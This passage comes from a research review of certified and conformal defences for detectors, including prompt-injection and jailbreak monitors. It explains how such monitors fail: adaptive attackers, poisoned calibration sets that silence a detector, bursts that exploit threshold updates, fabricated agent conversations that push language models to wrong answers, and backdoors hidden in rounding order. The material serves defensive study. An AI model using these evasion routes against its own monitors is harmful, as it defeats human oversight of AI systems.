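CPS certified no instruction in four of the twelve settings. Whenever either procedure certified an instruction, the measured miss rate stayed within the limit. But even the strictest limit allows a miss rate of one attack in ten, and one judge flagged 42% of harmless documents to meet it. PIGuard, a dedicated detector with no certificate, missed 15% of the BIPIA attacks and flagged 14% of harmless documents. An operator could compute the same binomial bound for PIGuard from a fresh sample of attacks.

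Jawad and colleagues state that the certificate does not cover adaptive adversaries and that a change in the attack mix, the users or the judge model can invalidate it. Changing the attack mix alone can greatly change the detection rate. For example, the jailbreak detector MTK caught almost no SAA attacks on Llama-3, although its average detection rate was much higher. A certificate based on that average would not usefully bound the number of missed attacks if an attacker used only SAA.

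Another test used a persistent attacker who submits up to 100 versions of each BIPIA attack and succeeds if any version gets through. An instruction that CRISP had certified at 10% let through no more than 7% of attacks, compared with 80% for one from the ordinary prompt optimiser GEPA. If attempts succeeded independently, a 2% miss rate would become 87% after 100 attempts, so versions of the same attack must mostly succeed or fail together. This result is encouraging, but the same instruction flagged 42% of harmless documents, and the certificate does not cover this test.

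### Noticing an unfamiliar kind of attack

Another approach is to detect that the attack mix has changed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes Persist-3, a detector that monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when no known attack method explains it. Persist-3 uses the protected model's internal activations to compute a conformal p-value for each prompt against each known method. For each method, it averages −ln p, which is large when a prompt is unusual for that method, over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if the smallest of these averages stays at or above a threshold for three steps in a row.

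The detection theorem requires the new method to differ enough from every known one. Let Δ be the smallest margin by which the expected evidence against any known method exceeds the threshold. With K known methods, n calibration prompts for each and a window of W prompts, the probability of an alarm once the new method fills the windows is at least

1 − 3K × exp(−2WΔ² / (ln(n + 1))²)

For K = 10, n = 99 and Δ = 1, a 95% guarantee needs a window of 68 prompts. With the ten-prompt window that Qian and colleagues use, Δ would have to be 2.6 for the same guarantee, and its largest possible value is about 3.6. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on misses for attacks that resemble known ones, and the attacker controls how close that resemblance is.

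In tests with eleven attack methods, Persist-3 detected 45.8% of switches to a method it had not seen. A version that accumulates evidence over the stream's whole history detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on 1,835 streams from a single known method. Detection was worse when prompts from known methods interrupted the new ones, which an informed attacker could arrange.

With Persist-3 added to MTK, the system stopped 47.1% of otherwise successful jailbreaks, up from 39.7% with MTK alone. Both figures assume that escalating a prompt prevents the harm. But the test streams contained only attacks. Harmless prompts probably don't resemble known attacks either, so an operator would have to separate them out before using the monitor.

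### Why the bound does not follow

The problem with an adaptive attacker can be set out in four steps:

1. The conformal proof limits misses for a new attack that is exchangeable with the calibration attacks.
2. An adaptive attacker learns how the detector responds, then chooses an input because the detector is likely to miss it.
3. Nobody chose the calibration attacks in response to this detector and threshold, so the new attack is not exchangeable with them.
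4. The proof therefore gives no limit on the miss rate against this attacker.

Collecting more attacks doesn't make the bound valid against an attacker who adapts. A million past attacks would determine the threshold very precisely, but the attacker only has to find an input that scores below it.

The argument removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that detection fails, because the attacker may search badly, or no permitted version of the attack may score below the threshold. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) shows how the guarantee weakens. If the distribution of scores under attack differs from the calibration distribution by a total variation distance of d, the limit on errors rises from α to α + d. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the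 same set of scores. With α = 5% and d = 20%, the limit is 25%. The operator doesn't know d before the attack, and a large d permits many errors but doesn't make them inevitable.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) treats a failure of exchangeability as a warning sign. It protects a software agent that uses estimates of each machine's remaining life to schedule maintenance. Above a cap, the estimate may stay constant, but it should never rise, and it should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. ConfGuard measures how far the estimates for untampered machines stray from this rule and escalates larger departures to a person. With a 5% target, it escalated 2.7% of clean readings. It also reduced the share of readings from healthy machines on which a covert attacker could succeed from 52.9% to 4.6%. The 4.6% is a measured result, because ConfGuard's proof limits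 only false alarms.

### Poisoned calibration data

Arunkumar and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the calibration data. Altering that data would let an attacker disable a conformal detector without breaking its false positive bound.

Suppose an operator has 99 supposedly harmless calibration files and a 5% limit on false positives, so the alarm sounds when a score exceeds the fifth-largest. An attacker gets five files with the highest possible score into the collection, labelled harmless. The fifth-largest score is now the maximum. No file can exceed it, so the detector never raises an alarm. With fewer planted files, the false positive rate falls gradually:

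| Planted files among the 99 | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0% |

The 5% bound holds in every row because planted high scores can only raise the threshold. An operator who monitored only false alarms would think the detector had improved.

The attacker can succeed without extreme scores by planting five copies of the file they plan to use later, because that file then can't score above the fifth-largest calibration score. Stricter limits reduce the number of files the attacker must plant, since they have to supply only a share α of the calibration set. At a 1% limit with 99 cases, one planted file is enough.

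Planting low scores does break the bound. If 50 of the 99 files are planted with very low scores, the threshold is the fifth-highest score among the 49 genuine files, and the average false positive rate rises to 10%. The same trick works against calibration on attacks. An attacker could send crude attacks that any detector catches, and the operator might collect 50 of them in a calibration set of 99. The threshold would then be the fifth-lowest score among the other 49 attacks, and the detector would miss 10% of attacks like those instead of 5%.

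### Calibrating to the worst permitted version

Robust conformal prediction allows for an attacker who knows everything about the detector, but assumes the attacker starts from an ordinary attack and can change it only up to a set limit. The operator calibrates on the version of each attack that is hardest to detect within that limit.

Let m(a) be the lowest score that any permitted version of attack a can have. The operator computes m for each of the n calibration attacks and sets the threshold t at the kth-lowest value, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Any version x̃ that the attacker submits has a score s(x̃) of at least m(a), so

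P(missed attack) ≤ P(m(a) < t) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α

The middle inequality follows from applying the usual ranking argument to worst-case scores. It requires the unaltered attacks to be exchangeable, but it still holds if the attacker chooses the alteration after studying the detector. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who writes an entirely new attack.

Operators usually cannot compute m(a) exactly for a large neural network. If they can prove that an alteration lowers a score by at most M, they can use s(a) − M as a lower bound on m(a), but they must lower the threshold by M to keep the same guaranteed miss rate. The invented detector from the opening section missed 10% of attacks and flagged 5% of harmless files at a threshold of 0.5. If an attacker can lower any score by up to 0.3, the operator needs a threshold of 0.2 to keep the miss rate at 10%, and the detector then flags 20% of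 harmless files. If the operator leaves the threshold at 0.5, attacks that score between 0.5 and 0.8 may escape, and the miss rate can reach 30%.

Most research on this method concerns classifiers with more than two labels. A conformal classifier returns a **prediction set**, which contains every label it can't rule out. Its **coverage** is the share of cases whose set contains the true label. When the true label is a type of attack, the classifier misses the attack if the set omits that label. Robust calibration makes the sets larger, so they contain the true label more often but are less informative.

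*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) recounts the method's early development. In 2021, Gendler and colleagues used randomized smoothing to limit how far an attacker can move the score. Their proof assumed an exact average over random noise, which an operator can only estimate by sampling. Yan and colleagues corrected this in 2024 by accounting for the sampling error. In the same year, Zargarbashi and colleagues extended worst-case bounds to poisoned calibration data, and Jeary and colleagues replaced smoothing with formal verification.

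Newer methods reduce the computation needed to find M or make M smaller, but the operator still has to allow for it. Among those that Li lists, one needs only a single yes-or-no certificate, and another uses networks whose design limits how quickly the score can change.

### Scoring only what the attacker cannot change

Li avoids this allowance by removing the attacker's influence on the score. He studies language models that read a written list of a network connection's features and sort the connection into one of five categories. An attacker directly controls some of these features, such as the number of packets sent.

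When the threshold was calibrated on clean traffic for 95% coverage, random changes to the features an attacker can control reduced coverage to 39% on the CIC-IDS-2018 benchmark and 9% on RT-IoT2022. Calibrating on traffic with similar random changes restored coverage to about 95%, but the average prediction set on CIC-IDS-2018 then contained 4.2 of the five labels, so an analyst would learn almost nothing from it. An attacker who tried 20 changes and kept the one with the worst score still reduced coverage on CIC-IDS-2018 to about 87% with one model and 76% to 79% with another.

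With calibration on altered traffic, coverage of one rare kind of attack was only 48%, well below the average. Using a separate threshold for each category, as Vovk suggests, raised the lowest coverage for any category on that benchmark to 98%, but made the prediction sets larger.

Li's alternative starts by changing the controllable features at random, recomputing everything that depends on them, and discarding every feature that moves. A packet rate is one example, because it depends on the packet count. If the score uses only the remaining features, no permitted attack can change it, however much the attacker knows. The ordinary guarantee then survives without a lower threshold. On RT-IoT2022, with an attacker who tries 20 changes, the results were:

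| Features scored | Accuracy without attack | Coverage under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.4% to 99.6% | 0% to 0.6% |
| All except those the attacker controls directly | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Only those that no permitted change affects | 85.7% to 92.2% | same as without attack |

Li tested the middle option with only one model, and it lost at most one percentage point of coverage under attack. The exact guarantee therefore sacrifices a lot compared with the small loss this attack caused. A stronger attack might exploit the remaining dependent features more successfully.

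The guarantee depends on a correct list of what attackers can change, and Li's list is open to doubt. The detector keeps features such as the connection's duration and the number of packets in the reply. A real attacker could probably change both by sending data slowly or requesting a larger file, and Li gives duration as an example of something attackers can influence. The random changes could also miss a dependency, so that the detector keeps a feature an attacker can change.

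### Adjusting the threshold as results arrive

Another response to changing attacks is to adjust the threshold continually. Gibbs and Candès proposed a simple rule in 2021. The operator starts with a working limit α₁ on misses and, after each attack, updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

where γ is a step size and eₜ is 1 for a missed attack and 0 for a caught one. A miss reduces the working limit, which lowers the threshold and makes the detector stricter. A caught attack relaxes it slightly.

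The rule does not require exchangeability. After T attacks, the average miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT), even if an adversary chose every attack. With α = α₁ = 5% and γ = 0.01, the difference is less than one percentage point after 10,000 attacks.

This average can hide a burst of misses. Suppose an attacker sends 950 crude attacks and the detector catches them all. Each catch raises the working limit by 0.05 percentage points, so the limit climbs from 5% to 52.5%. Each miss lowers it by 0.95 percentage points. If the attacker then sends attacks that score low enough, more than 50 in a row can get through before the detector becomes strict again, and the attacker may have needed only one. The average miss rate over the whole sequence is still about 5.5%.

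The rule also requires the operator to learn the outcome of every attack, including the missed ones. If the operator learns only about attacks the detector caught, eₜ is always 0 and the working limit keeps rising. The threshold rises with it, and the detector misses more and more attacks.

### Attacks on the guarantee itself

An attacker can make a conformal system useless without reducing its coverage. Bao and colleagues alter images to make the prediction sets as large as possible. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 increased the average set for one CIFAR-10 classifier from 2.00 to 7.29 of the ten labels. Coverage stayed close to its 90% target because they had also attacked the calibration images, which kept those images exchangeable with the test images. An established attack enlarged the same classifier's sets almost as much, to an average of 7.07 labels. If a system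 sends every ambiguous case to human reviewers, an attack like this could overwhelm them.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured a loss of coverage caused by social pressure among language models. They calibrated four models for 90% coverage while each answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then showed the models a fabricated conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell to 74%. The questions hadn't changed, so correcting for a different mix of questions would not help.

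An attacker who chooses targets carefully can sharply reduce coverage on them with little effect on overall coverage. In one test, an attacker who didn't know the correct answers applied pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the combined system was least confident. Coverage fell from 92% to 52% on those questions, but only from 90% to 86% overall.

Hu and Su also tested a safety rule under which the system acts alone if the prediction set contains one answer and otherwise consults a person. On questions where the pressure had changed the system's preferred answer from right to wrong, the combination of four models acted on the wrong answer in 12% of cases, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, in 71%. The effect varies widely between models, and Gemma-9B kept 90% coverage when it had its own threshold. Hu and Su supplied the fabricated conversations directly and did not attack a deployed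 system of agents.

Calibrating under the same social pressure restored coverage to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers. The system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when calibrated and used without pressure. This remedy also requires the operator to know in advance which questions the attacker will target.

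## What a correct certificate leaves unprotected

Poisoned calibration data, social pressure and adaptive attackers all break an assumption that a proof depends on. A protected system can also fail when the theorem is true and its statistical assumptions hold, because the theorem covers less than people expect. In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that because of this gap, certified robustness does not yet imply security. They mostly discuss classifiers, but most of the argument applies to detectors too.

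### Certificates for attacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius is a safe distance from the nearest input that the model classifies differently, although researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already changed the model's answer, the nearest different answer may be the correct one. Their first theorem states that a certified input's label may be right or wrong, so a certificate doesn't show whether somebody has attacked the input.

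A classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer with probability 0.75 everywhere would have a certified radius of 0.34 on every image under randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5. If that answer were "no alarm", the detector would certify every attack as harmless. Each certificate would correctly guarantee that changes within the radius don't alter the answer, but an operator could not use it to tell whether an image was an attack.

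Under the theorem, certificates can still be useful against a limited attacker. An operator who accepts only images with a certified L2 radius of at least 0.5 will refuse any image whose predicted label an attacker changed with an alteration smaller than 0.5. However, an attacker who alters the image by 3.0 can reach a point where every image within 0.5 has the same wrong label. The certificate then looks the same as one for a clean image, and the operator has no original to compare the altered image with.

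The theorem applies to certificates that guarantee an answer is stable. Xiang and colleagues' backdoor certificate instead guarantees an alarm for every backdoor that meets their condition, so it doesn't have this weakness.

### An attacker who measures distance differently

A certificate may cover alterations up to a certain L2 norm while the attacker's limit is on the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single number. Cullen and colleagues' second theorem shows how much of a certificate survives the switch. For an image with d numbers and a certified radius r in the Lp norm, the certificate covers Lq attacks only up to

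min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)) × r

With p = 2, q = ∞ and d = 3,072, the factor is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. An L2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees only that no change of up to 0.018 to every number can alter the label. If all 3,072 numbers change by that amount, the squares already add up to 1. On larger images, the same radius covers even less:

| Certified L2 radius | Even change covered, 3,072 numbers | Even change covered, 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels) |
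|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 steps of 255 | 0.3 steps |
| 1.0 | 4.6 steps | 0.7 steps |
| 3.0 | 13.8 steps | 2.0 steps |

Pixel values change in whole steps, so on the larger image a radius of 1 doesn't cover an attacker who changes every value by one step.

In the other direction the factor is 1, so an L∞ certificate for changes of up to 0.018 covers L2 attacks only up to 0.018. An attacker allowed a slightly larger L2 change can apply all of it to one input value, which exceeds the L∞ limit.

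The theorem shows that the certificate doesn't cover some alterations, but it doesn't show that any of them changes the label. Cullen and colleagues go too far when they write that switching norms can negate any certificate, because alterations inside the certified region still can't change the label, whichever norm the attacker uses.

One proposed remedy is to design certificates for the expected attacker and to widen their coverage, possibly by combining several certificates. Each certificate adds computation, and an attacker may still mix kinds of change that the certificates cover only separately. If a defender has certified an image for an L2 radius of 1 and, separately, for changes of up to 8 steps per number, an attacker can get outside both certified regions by changing one number by 50 steps and all the others by 8.

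Even with the right norm, what a radius means depends on the data set. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 might enclose every other image in one data set and none in another.

### Large changes that look natural

Attacked inputs tend to lie near a boundary between classes, so they might have smaller certified radii than clean ones. Cullen and colleagues say this could help an operator rank inputs by risk, but they stress that no theory supports it. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) had already shown that an attacker can aim for a large radius as well as a wrong label.

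The Shadow Attack does not limit the norm of the change it makes to an image. It searches for a change that makes a smoothed classifier give the same wrong label to as many noisy copies of the image as possible. To keep the image looking natural, the search penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, shifts in average colour, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The resulting changes mostly lighten and darken the image smoothly. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook.

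Among images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the attack always found an adversarial example. A version restricted to grey changes succeeded on 98.5%. The average certified radii were:

| Data set | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
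| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true at only one of the three noise levels. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels as targets there because trying them all would have taken too long, so a more thorough attack might do better.

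On CIFAR-10, an operator who refused images with small radii would tend to refuse more natural images than attacked ones. On ImageNet with σ = 1.00, the same rule would help a little. Refusing images with radii below 0.64 would stop about half of the attacked images and, if the radii are roughly normally distributed, about a fifth of the natural ones. An attacker who knew the threshold could search for images with radii above it.

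Certificates that don't rely on random noise were also vulnerable. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with CROWN-IBP, a method based on interval bounds. When the certificates covered changes of up to 8 steps in each color value, about 33% of attacked images received a wrong label and a certificate, while only 28% to 29% of natural images received the correct label and a certificate.

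All of these certificates were correct, because each guaranteed only that no small change to the submitted image could alter its label. Ghiasi and colleagues do not test a fix, and they advise caution in treating a certificate as evidence that a label is correct. A guarantee against smooth shading would need a separate proof, as a guarantee against rotations does.

### Rounding errors

The Shadow Attack works from outside the certified region. Rounding errors can allow attacks inside it, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers store only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Calculating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

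Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited such errors. For a linear classifier, they computed the certified radius in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and moved the input that far towards the boundary. They then tried many nearby representable values, looking for one that changed the label without exceeding the radius. They counted successes in two ways. The weaker test measured the alteration with ordinary software, which may also round its size down. The stricter one required a guaranteed upper limit on its true size to be within the radius. In theory, every success rate below should be zero:

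| Target | Success, weaker test | Success, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers of handwritten digits, highest of 45 | 23.2% | 0.16% |
| Neural network, certified by a mixed-integer solver | 15.8% | not tested |
| Neural network, certified by β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |

Many of these violations have little practical importance. In one example, the rounding error in the radius was in the 13th decimal place, which gives an attacker almost no advantage. But the error depends on the model and the data, and Jin and colleagues produced rounding errors of up to about 1,000 with extreme values. A fixed safety margin cannot replace a proof because, as they note, one can easily construct a linear classifier that remains open to attack after the defender subtracts 0.1 from its radius.

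They repair this with rounded interval arithmetic. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for every quantity, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up at each step, and reports the lower limit of the radius. The repair reduced the success rate on random linear classifiers to zero under both tests. They did not test the repair on neural networks.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a gap that remains after this repair. Interval arithmetic bounds what the network would compute with exact numbers, but the deployed network also rounds its calculations. The rounded result depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. If that order is unknown or varies, the bounds may not contain the network's actual output.

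Szász and colleagues turned this into a backdoor by building sums like the one above into a classifier of handwritten digits, so that a particular order of addition or number format made the classifier give wrong answers. Running in PyTorch on a graphics card, one of these classifiers was 98.11% accurate when it processed images in batches of ten, but only 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

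They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on their networks. All ten missed the backdoor that depended on the number format and another that depended on a rare order of addition. That order never occurred in the eight environments they tested, so triggering the second backdoor remains a theoretical possibility. They proved that such networks exist but didn't estimate how often ordinary networks behave differently from their certified versions. An attacker would have to supply the model and know a good deal about how the operator runs it.

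Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations, precision and rounding rules in deployment and having the verifier follow them exactly, but they have not built such a system. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can have a known limit on rounding error. Cullen and colleagues recommend learning from OpenDP, an open software project for differential privacy (a way of publishing statistics that limits what they reveal about any individual). Its developers check both the code and the proofs.

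### Attackers who use the certificate

A certificate shows an attacker where not to search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack on this, which works in two stages:

1. No label change is possible within the certified radius of the current image, so the attack jumps just beyond it. It repeats this until the label changes.
2. The altered image may now have a certified radius of its own, within which every image has the same wrong label. The attack moves back towards the original by almost that distance and repeats.

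Suppose the first stage ends at an image that is 2.0 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.4. The attacker can move back to just over 1.6 from the original and still be sure the image will get the wrong label.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attack succeeded on 91% of images with a median alteration of 0.83. PGD, a standard attack that follows the gradient, succeeded on 92% with a median of 0.92 and took about four times as long. On ImageNet, the attack's median was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for PGD, but it succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82%. The medians include only successful attacks, so the ImageNet difference may partly reflect which images each attack succeeded on. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence because the success rates were nearly equal, and there the attack's median alteration was about 10% smaller than PGD's.

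None of these attacks enters a certified region, so the certificates stay valid. To keep attackers from learning the certified radius, *Et Tu Certifications* proposes releasing only the predicted label, since anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from the vote shares. Cullen and colleagues leave tests of this defence to future work and acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a substitute model. The defence also can't stop a white-box attacker, who can compute the certificates directly.

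Attackers can also try to prevent certification. Some systems compute a certificate for each input during use and send uncertified inputs to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) demonstrates backdoors that make certification fail when a trigger is present. A supplier who controls training can optimise for this failure directly. An attacker who can only add training data can add randomly labelled images containing the trigger, which stops the model from learning a confident answer for inputs with the trigger.

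In tests of both methods on handwritten digits, the trigger was a small white square and the certificates covered changes of up to 2% of the pixel range. The supplier's attack reduced the share of triggered images that received a certificate from 97.2% to 14.6%, while the share for ordinary images barely changed. With poisoned data, the share fell from 92.3% to 15.7% for a model trained on adversarial examples. Across all experiments, poisoning 1% of the data reduced the share by up to 95 percentage points.

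A result from Lorenz and colleagues also illustrates the position paper's first theorem. They poisoned five models, each trained to be provably robust to a different size of change. The models' accuracy on triggered images averaged 8.8%. The model trained for the largest changes still received certificates for 93.6% of these images, so many of its certified answers must have been wrong.

Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that sends uncertified apps to human reviewers. Suppose the store receives 10,000 apps a day and 5% fail certification, so reviewers must check 500. An attacker then puts the trigger into a software library that 3,000 of the apps use, and only 15% of those apps still receive certificates. The reviewers must now check 2,900 apps a day, almost six times as many, even if none of the additional apps are malicious.

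Existing backdoor defences had little or no effect when Lorenz and colleagues adapted them to this attack. The certificate of Xiang and colleagues would not apply either, because these backdoors have no single target class. An operator can provide enough fallback capacity to handle every input, but that removes much of the reason for automating the task. The operator would need less fallback capacity if there were a proved limit on how often an attacker can force a refusal. Zhou and colleagues provide such a limit by guaranteeing that a patch cannot cause a warning.

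If a backdoor stays inactive during evaluation, the certified rate measured then doesn't hold once the trigger appears. More generally, a certificate based on observed behaviour does not cover behaviour that changes after observation ends, as Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

### Security theatre or partial protection

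In the position paper, Cullen and colleagues warn that today's certificates may provide more security theatre than security, making people feel safer without protecting them much. They worry that words such as "guarantee" encourage complacency. A company that believes its model is certified against adversarial examples may see no need for other protection, and would then be more exposed than one that knew its model was vulnerable.

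They consider two replies. The first is that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They accept this but think theatre is the more likely result. The second is that certification is still a tool for specialists, who understand its limits. They answer that specialists also need those limits stated clearly, and that managers and customers who rely on certified systems may not understand the limits at all.

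Cullen and colleagues give the first reply too little weight. A valid certificate rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. The Shadow Attack needed large alterations, and the certificate-aware attack had to stay outside the certified region. An operator can direct other controls at the remaining attacks, for example by screening for unusual shading, limiting repeated queries or sending doubtful cases to a person. Cullen and colleagues also want certificates to be part of a wider process, and they cite the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, both of which treat risk as something to monitor continuously.

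When a certificate is combined with other controls, it is valuable only if the remaining attacks are harder to carry out or easier to notice. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack images looked natural, so a human reviewer might accept them. The certificate also uses computing time and staff that could go to another control. Cullen and colleagues complain that operators can rarely compare these demands. An annual competition uses shared hardware to compare verifiers based on interval bounds, but it leaves out randomized smoothing.

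The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people use certificates alongside other controls or in place of them. Cullen and colleagues offer no measurements of this, but they cite studies of how people respond to explanations of differential privacy and call for similar work on certification.

A useful experiment would give three groups of security staff the same detector with different descriptions. One group would read that it is "certified robust", another would read the exact condition certified, and the third would see only test results. Each group would then say which attacks the detector stops and which other controls they would keep. If the first group dropped controls that the others kept, that would support the charge that certification is security theatre. If the group that read the exact condition kept those controls, better labelling might solve most of the problem.

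Evidence from deployments would have to include the attacks that operators discover and the share of them that fall inside the certified region. A low share could mean that the certificate covers attacks nobody would attempt, or that attackers switched to methods outside the region because of the certificate. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare certified systems with similar systems that have no certificate. They could also give skilled attackers equal time against two complete systems with the same budget, one with a certificate and one with the money spent on other controls instead.

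Such comparisons may have to wait, because Cullen and colleagues describe certification research as far from practical use. But the experiment with security staff can be run without a deployed system.
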